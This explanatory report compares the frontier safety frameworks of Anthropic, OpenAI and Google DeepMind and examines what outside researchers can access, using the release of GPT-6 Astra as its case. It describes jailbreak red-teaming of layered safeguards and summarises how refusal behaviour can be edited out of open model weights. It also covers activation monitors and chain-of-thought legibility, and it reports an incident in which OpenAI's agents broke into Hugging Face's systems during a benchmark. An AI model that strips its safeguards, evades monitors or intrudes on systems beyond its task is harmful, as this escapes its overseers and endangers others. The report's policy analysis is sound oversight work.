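# What frontier safety frameworks leave open to outside researchers above their capability thresholds

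## Kinds of outside access and the people who seek it

Frontier safety frameworks are published policies in which AI companies say how they will guard against severe harm from their most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one, and all three tie stronger protections to higher levels of dangerous ability. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to a limited set of organisations that day and to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers over the following days. Many people could therefore soon use Astra, but what an outside safety researcher could examine depends on which part of the model they want to see, at what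 point in its life, and on what terms with OpenAI.

Under a frontier safety framework, a company picks out a few kinds of severe harm and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much easier to cause. Staff then test what the model can do, in what are called capability evaluations, and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, or if the company cannot rule that out, the protections attached to the threshold apply. This process took about a month for OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench,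 a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 more recent ones. They also set Astra to attack a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on all this evidence. The company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group.

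### What there is to see in a model

A language model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. When someone sends it text, the software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the model is processing that text, and they are the closest thing to a record of what happens inside the model. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every word fragment that could come next, and the software uses those scores to pick one.

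A gradient measures how much a model's error, by some chosen measure, would change if each weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, so it changes the weights and can change the model's behaviour, including behaviour learned in safety training.

Each of these lets a researcher study the model in ways that conversation does not. With activations, a researcher can look for an internal pattern that accompanies lying, even when the model's answer looks innocent. Gradients let a researcher search systematically for the inputs or small internal changes that bring out a hidden ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attacks on a model's internals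 uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed entirely.

Newer models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI does not offer the raw version to ordinary users. The user interface can show a summary, but not reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found up to 80% of the summaries missing on long simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about the model's misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would need the raw text to check that finding on Astra.

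Safeguards limit which of the model's abilities a user can access. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifier guards are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. In Astra, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model screens the response and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors Astra's activations as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the output pauses until a further check clears it. A reduced-safeguard version of the model has some of these layers weakened or removed. Evaluators call a version without refusal training "helpful-only".

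Safeguards make a model harder to misuse, but also harder to measure. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark that OpenAI had taken from expert answers. When staff counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and a researcher can't determine where with access only to a version that refuses.

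### Depth, breadth and timing

Writers on outside testing usually divide access into three levels. Black-box access shows a researcher only the model's outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information or a less restricted version of the model, and white-box access lets the researcher see or alter the internals. Sources draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues list both the raw chain of thought and the helpful-only version under black-box access, presumably because the tester still only sends prompts and reads text. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, uses the same levels but puts the raw chain of thought under grey-box access. It also counts full access to the weights as part of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues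 point out that a company can let outsiders work with the internals through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. A company that advertises "grey-box access" therefore tells researchers little unless it also lists what it will share.

All of this concerns depth, meaning what an outsider can see or change. Access also has breadth, meaning how many people get it, and the two are easy to confuse. A company can say it has "expanded access" when it sells more subscriptions to a heavily guarded model or when it lets a single laboratory read the chain of thought. Companies with closed models tend to give many people shallow access and reserve deep access for a few, partly for security. An evaluator who can read the probabilities behind each word may be able to work out the model's size and design, and one who can switch off the safeguards could misuse the model or leak a way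 round them. A developer can provide both depth and breadth by publishing its model's weights for download, which gives everybody the deepest kind of access.

Access also differs in timing. Only access before release can change the decision to release, but access afterwards lets far more people examine the model, and they examine the version the public uses, which may differ from the one evaluators received weeks earlier. The length of access matters too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. The evaluator Apollo Research had three days to evaluate Astra.

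Some models are never released, and a company may use them internally for months. Models can also cause harm before release. Before Astra came out, OpenAI's agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a released model has unreleased versions. The public can use Astra, but only OpenAI and the few testers it has admitted can use the helpful-only version.

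### Five positions, one request

Suppose several people outside OpenAI want Astra to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows an attacker could use a given software flaw. Defenders write these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use them too.

Independent researchers, such as academics or people at small charities, study a model without having been chosen by its developer, and they use the same product as every other customer. In OpenAI's own tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of exploit requests. A researcher may be more interested in the refusal than in the exploit, and may want to rephrase the request a few hundred times to find out when the model stops refusing. But repeated attempts at exploit work can lead OpenAI to restrict an account and, in more worrying cases, to suspend or ban it. OpenAI concedes that this kind of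 enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

A vetted professional user has a job that calls for the restricted capability. OpenAI runs a programme for security defenders. Under its looser Daybreak Blue setting, Astra completed 92% of the same kind of request, but on a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests it fully completed only 3.5%. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals verify their identity and must turn on stronger account security. A parallel programme serves biologists. In November the company added a specialist model for finding and fixing software flaws, announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, and security teams apply to use it through Daybreak. These users get more answers but do not get to see more of the model, and OpenAI continues to monitor them.

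A selected evaluator is an outside organisation that the company picks to test a model under agreed terms. Four private firms searched Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards. A special interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, and they could use this to adjust their next attempt. Irregular, a security laboratory, instead measured how well Astra attacks, and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware.

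Government institutes do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The British institute put Astra into simulated hacking contests and could read Astra's raw chain of thought while it wrote malicious code for a fictional software project. The reasoning often included whether an attack was out of bounds before Astra went ahead with it. A Daybreak user would have received the code without that reasoning.

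People who only review documents never use the model, so they do not come away with an exploit. OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios of biological attack to test its safeguards against. It did not publish them because they might help an attacker, but it showed them to a few trusted outsiders for comment. Such reviewers can judge whether the company is preparing for the right dangers, but they cannot test whether the defences hold and must rely on what the documents report.

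Everyone here except the independent researcher needs OpenAI's agreement, and even the independent researcher can lose an account, so it matters what the company has committed to do.

### Required, permitted, forbidden or not mentioned

A company can give outside researchers generous access without being obliged to. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a helpful-only version of Astra with the classifier guards switched off. That is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to do in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to do it, or that SecureBio could complain if it got less access to the next model. In August OpenAI had also said that it would test Astra with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", but that promise covered only one model and let OpenAI choose the organizations.

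The text of a framework shows whether the company is obliged to grant access. It may require, permit, forbid or not mention each form of access. If it requires access, a company that refuses is breaking its own published policy, and anyone can point that out. If it permits access, it names the option but leaves the choice to the company. If it forbade access, researchers would have no reason to ask. Silence has much the same practical effect as permission, because the company can still say yes or no, but it gives outsiders even less to argue from, since nothing shows that the policy's writers considered the request.

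The question of what frameworks leave open to outside researchers has to specify the kind of access, because a general phrase can leave much undecided. The EU's code of practice, for example, commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues observe that the code does not spell out what appropriate access means in practice, and they sketch three readings, ranging from a bare prompt window to full white-box access. Similarly, a company framework that requires external testing above a threshold obliges the company to allow some external testing, but not necessarily to let testers read the chain of thought or fine-tune the model, or to admit researchers it did not choose.

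## What each framework requires above its thresholds

All three companies have revised their frameworks, so the commitments outsiders can hold a company to depend on which version applies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and has revised it four times since. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, first appeared in May 2024 and reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which still applies.

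On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorts its tests by High and Critical levels in the same three fields as version 2 of the framework. The similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate OpenAI document that explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI had promised only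 to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, so the age of the text does not by itself show a broken promise.

### Anthropic: from fixed levels to arguments

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied from May 2025 until February 2026. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and it set out what counted as adequate in numbered sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

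The Deployment Standard, one of ASL-3's two parts, dealt with misuse. Before opening a model to the public, Anthropic had to put its safeguards through intensive red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Access controls combined with monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. Some people could therefore use a dangerous model under different safeguards from the public's, including for safety testing.

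Anthropic's (2026) policy page still has the non-binding plans from October 2024 for putting this into practice. They include classifier guards, monitoring and a tiered access system. Under that system, Anthropic would assess a potential partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed work, and could then adjust the safeguards for that partner.

The Security Standard dealt with theft of the weights. In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft.

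Version 3 keeps the name ASL-3 for protections that Anthropic already has in place. For more capable models, Anthropic no longer lists controls in advance, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". Instead, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. A developer could support that argument with any safeguards that work. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks third parties should ultimately judge such arguments, probably under national regulation.

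The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the previous policy, the company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. It promises only the measures it expects to achieve alone, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

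This matters more for some thresholds than for others. The first threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifier guards, exemptions from those guards for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but does not guarantee that it will do so against attackers who keep adapting.

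The second threshold covers models that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even such teams could not reliably jailbreak or steal the model. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It does not say it expects to meet the industry standard, so it could cross this threshold, fall short of its own recommendation and still comply with its policy.

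Of two more thresholds, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible. The other covers the automation of research in key fields, above all AI. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking ability would not cross any threshold on that ground alone.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safeguards, but says these goals are not hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are more binding. When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures. It may therefore change the terms on which outsiders use a model, provided it reports changes that matter to its safeguards.

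### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's thresholds are meant to identify models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk without ready precedent. OpenAI applies both levels in three fields.

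In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

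In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

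The third field is AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which progress equal to a model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

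When a model reaches High in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must tighten security. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before external release, and cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use. Self-improvement requires only the tighter security. When a model reaches Critical in any of the three fields, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

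For either level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not say how low the risk must be. An appendix gives examples, not meant as a checklist, of how OpenAI might argue that its safeguards are sufficient at High. OpenAI could show that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that the people with access will not use the model for severe harm. The last approach, which OpenAI calls trust-based access, can involve identity checks, usage limits, and different rules for different users on fine-tuning the model or even obtaining its weights. Because restricting access can count as a safeguard, OpenAI could give vetted researchers access to a High model without first making it safe for everyone.

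*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when version 2 was new, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but criticized this vagueness, objecting that OpenAI never explained how much assurance would be enough. It pointed out that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability at any level, so the phrase adds little to the word "High".

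### Google DeepMind: separate tracks for security and deployment

Google's main thresholds are critical capability levels, or CCLs. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to make them possible. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, because a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan.

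Three CCLs concern misuse. The first covers models that give actors with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. The second applies the same standard to high-impact cyberattacks. The third, which Google labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Neither of the other companies has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in version 2.

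The two remaining CCLs concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one if Google has used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

In version 3.1 Google added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and mark harm that would be significant but not severe. One of the two TCLs covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, applies when a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Google then periodically reassesses the danger, including from high-risk use inside the company.

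Security and deployment follow separate tracks. The security track protects the weights from theft and tampering, and Google recommends a level of protection for each CCL. But Google may accept less protection for a model if it judges existing security adequate or thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The deployment track covers use of the model. Staff build safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, they must also write a safety case, which is an argument showing how the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. Colleagues or outsiders could in principle examine this argument. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model outside the company. These deployment conditions do not apply to further development under either the misuse or the AI research thresholds. They apply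 to internal use only under the AI research thresholds, and only when that use is high-risk.

Google may release a model privately to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment, provided the governance body accepts the remaining risk assuming the model has reached a CCL. Google may also count a small audience in favour of a release when it judges the safeguards. The framework doesn't require Google to give outside researchers access, but it does give Google a reason to treat access for a few of them as less dangerous than a public launch.

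| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help for people with basic training to make known weapons; a substitute for rare experts in making new ones | High: help for novices with known threats. Critical: help for experts with new threats, or a full production cycle without people | CCL for severe added harm and TCL for significant harm; both include radiological and nuclear weapons |
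| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened systems through unknown flaws, or invents and runs new attacks alone | One CCL, for severe added harm |
| AI research | Full automation of research staff, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress | High: a capable assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation | One CCL for substantial acceleration, one for full automation |
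| Other thresholds | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None | CCL for manipulation; TCL for stealth and situational awareness |
| Main duties | Maintain ASL-3 protections or better; report on risks; further measures for automated research | High: security controls and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Adequate security for the weights; a safety case before external release of a model at a CCL |
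| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body that the framework does not name |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Industry recommendations do not bind Anthropic; board and trust must approve a case that relies heavily on the comparison | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | Google may accept weaker security or weigh rivals' safeguards in its risk assessment |

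### Who decides, and which models have crossed

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then pass their decision on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. The status of the preparedness team, which does the underlying work, is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial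 Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI responded that the team remains.

Google added a one-paragraph description of its governance to version 3.1 of its framework, but the description names no person or committee. An outside researcher who wanted to appeal a decision would not learn from the framework whom to contact.

Companies have often declared a threshold crossed as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections for the first time because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High too. The Critical rating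 for Astra on 1 September 2026 rested instead on working attacks that the model had built in OpenAI's tests.

Thresholds for AI research have been harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the one then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the newer threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models.

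Google's framework does not promise a public announcement when a model reaches a CCL. If such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments, and it may consider informing other organisations. Whether outside researchers learn that a model has reached a CCL may therefore depend on what Google chooses to publish with it.

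### When rivals have weaker safeguards

All three frameworks make some allowance for what competitors do, and OpenAI's is the most explicit. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

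When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This is right about the change in direction but omits the clause's conditions. The critic of version 2 quoted above was more favourable, thinking that a promise to disclose the change was better than no promise, but doubted that OpenAI would stay ahead of its rival.

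Google's allowance is looser. If a rival's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also apply weaker security if that matches other developers' security for similar models. Google does not commit to announcing when it relies on these comparisons, or to remaining safer than the rival. It argues that certain protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

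Anthropic addresses the same concern by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. When it relies on what it calls marginal risk, it argues that its models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. If the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain this comparison in its Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve.

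Anthropic does, however, commit to delays in two cases. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't match them. Both commitments depend on strong or clear evidence about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

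None of these clauses mentions outside researchers. If a company lowered its safeguards because a rival had done so, researchers might find its public model easier to study, since fewer requests would be refused, but they would gain no additional access to the model's internals.

### Astra and the Critical clause

In version 2, OpenAI committed to halting development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards. It also wrote that it did not yet have any Critical models and expected to update the framework before one reached that level. Only the halt is a duty, but together the two statements suggest that OpenAI would write the standard, revise the framework and then continue development.

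On 7 August, before it had settled on a rating for Astra, OpenAI announced a pause that covered only work that fell short of its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. However, the framework uses the word "halt", and it also calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

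Some work on Astra continued. OpenAI said that by 18 August part of the model's training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI had also suspended one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it rated the existing version of Astra Critical. It released that version on 3 September.

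OpenAI's post of 18 August described stricter isolation for code that models write and run, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards at Astra's level must robustly prevent malicious users from writing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative, during development and after release. The system card, published on the day of the launch, gave more detail on how OpenAI had tested these safeguards.

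This comes closer to a Critical standard than anything in version 2, but it consists mostly of aims and of results for one model. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not give a minimum that a Critical model must reach, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have stopped the release. The revised framework, where such a standard would belong, had not appeared.

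OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections, and that the result "sufficiently minimize[d]" the risk of severe harm. It defended the release on the basis of Astra's own safeguards. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it did not discuss the duty to halt, explain why the update had not come first, or invoke the clause on weaker rivals.

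On one reading, OpenAI kept to its framework. The clause requires it to specify safeguards, not to publish them, and staff may have settled on a Critical standard internally before the work in question resumed. OpenAI could also argue that the duty to halt applies to models that have reached Critical, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until 1 September, when the new protections were already in place. Elsewhere, the framework allows development of a Critical model to continue under sufficient safeguards.

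If the duty to halt begins only with a formal rating, OpenAI can keep developing a model it suspects of being Critical for as long as the assessment takes, which in this case was more than three weeks. On 18 August the company said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, so it seems to have continued development while still specifying at least some of them. Whether that broke the duty to halt depends on what OpenAI had specified internally and when, and outsiders do not have that record. The expectation about updating the framework is easier to judge, because OpenAI reached Critical and released the model with version 2 unchanged.

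Well before the Astra release, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in its discussion of version 2 that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also questioned whether the framework was strong enough to constrain the company, and predicted that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted. The Astra release supports the first point, since the general phrase about minimising risk served as the Critical standard.

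In late September, however, OpenAI decided against releasing the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Leadership was evidently willing to hold back a product on safety grounds under the same unrevised framework. But the framework contains no such bar for a Critical model, so an outside evaluator who tests one can't tell from it what finding would be serious enough to delay a release.

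## Access to model weights and internal activity

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the company that built it cannot screen the answers with its classifiers, close the account or recall the copy. The holder can also remove the model's refusal training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this without any further training in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and averaged the activations for each group of requests. The difference between the averages gave them a pattern that accompanied refusal. After they edited a model's weights so that it could no longer produce this pattern, it mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all its other abilities.

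Google gives the same reason for protecting weights at its misuse thresholds: someone who obtains or alters them may be able to remove the safeguards and gain access to all of the model's dangerous capabilities. For models that speed up AI research, it adds that a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build even stronger ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, eleven of which include measures to secure the weights. One of those companies, Magic, wrote that its other protections generally depend on the models being "securely in our possession".

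### Security standards and the RAND scale

Google and Anthropic set some of their security targets using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. Each higher security level (SL) corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker.

| RAND level | Attackers it should withstand | Use in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google's starting point for "level 2+", which it recommends for all misuse CCLs |
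| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that substantially accelerate AI research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google, for full automation of AI research; Anthropic's industry recommendation for new weapons and for automated research |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Google recommended level 2 for its misuse CCLs until April 2026, when version 3.1 raised this to level 2+. To protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, level 2+ adds measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google does not recommend a higher level for biological weapons because the people a model would help most with these weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it expects defenders to automate as well, and doubts that the benefits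 of stricter security would outweigh the harm to innovation.

Level 3 may include controls that stop anyone from reaching the weights alone. Level 4 may also isolate the weights and strengthen data-centre security, though Google emphasises that the whole field must adopt Level 4. Google uses RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined the ASL-3 Security Standard by the attackers it should protect against, which were criminal and activist hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase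 the harm the excluded groups could do. It expected meeting the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls. A second person had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, a slow connection gives security staff time to notice and block a theft. In version 3.4, Anthropic does not list these measures and refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls".

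OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not use the RAND scale. For a High model, OpenAI requires least privilege, meaning people get only the access their work calls for. Access must be "strictly limited", and OpenAI may ask for additional approvals. Outside auditors regularly check the controls. The company's Frontier Governance Framework lists approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights.

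OpenAI has not published an equivalent standard for Critical models. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

### Approved outsiders

These rules target unauthorised access. Google's glossary defines security mitigations as measures to prevent "unauthorized modification or exfiltration of model weights by unauthorized actors". This definition does not stop Google from giving a copy of the weights to a researcher it has authorised. OpenAI comes closest to saying it might do this, since it lists the release of weights among the terms that can differ between users under trust-based access.

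Some other companies limit access by role. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta's policy restricts high-risk models to a core research team. Microsoft gives core research, safety and security teams as examples of who may access the weights of its most capable models. Under rules like these, an outside researcher would probably have to join such a team to get access.

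Researchers approved to hold a copy of the weights would still have to pay to protect it. Google's recommended security level applies to the weights wherever they are, so a university that held them would presumably need the same protection as Google. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly required the company to document how a model would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore expected some outside organisations to host its models, and a large cloud provider might well qualify. A university department would struggle to defend itself against organised crime and corporate spies. Very few independent researchers could afford to comply, although the rules don't ban them from holding weights.

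A researcher who works on the company's premises doesn't need a second copy of the weights, but she becomes an insider. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy classified insiders by their access, regardless of skill or intentions. "Basic" insiders had no access to systems that process the weights, while "sophisticated" insiders had standing access or could request it temporarily. A visiting academic with a two-week account on those systems would count as a sophisticated insider, a risk the ASL-3 standard did not cover. Anthropic could admit her without breaking the standard, but it could not cite the standard as evidence that she could not steal the weights.

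OpenAI limits interface access to model parameters (the weights) to "authorized personnel", and elsewhere in the same list it describes personnel as employees and contractors. If the word has the same meaning in both places, a visiting researcher would need a contract with the company whose claims she came to check. Charnock and colleagues suggest treating researchers as other industries treat auditors, with temporary accounts that expire automatically and access only to what the role requires. That would be consistent with least privilege and would not make the researcher a member of staff.

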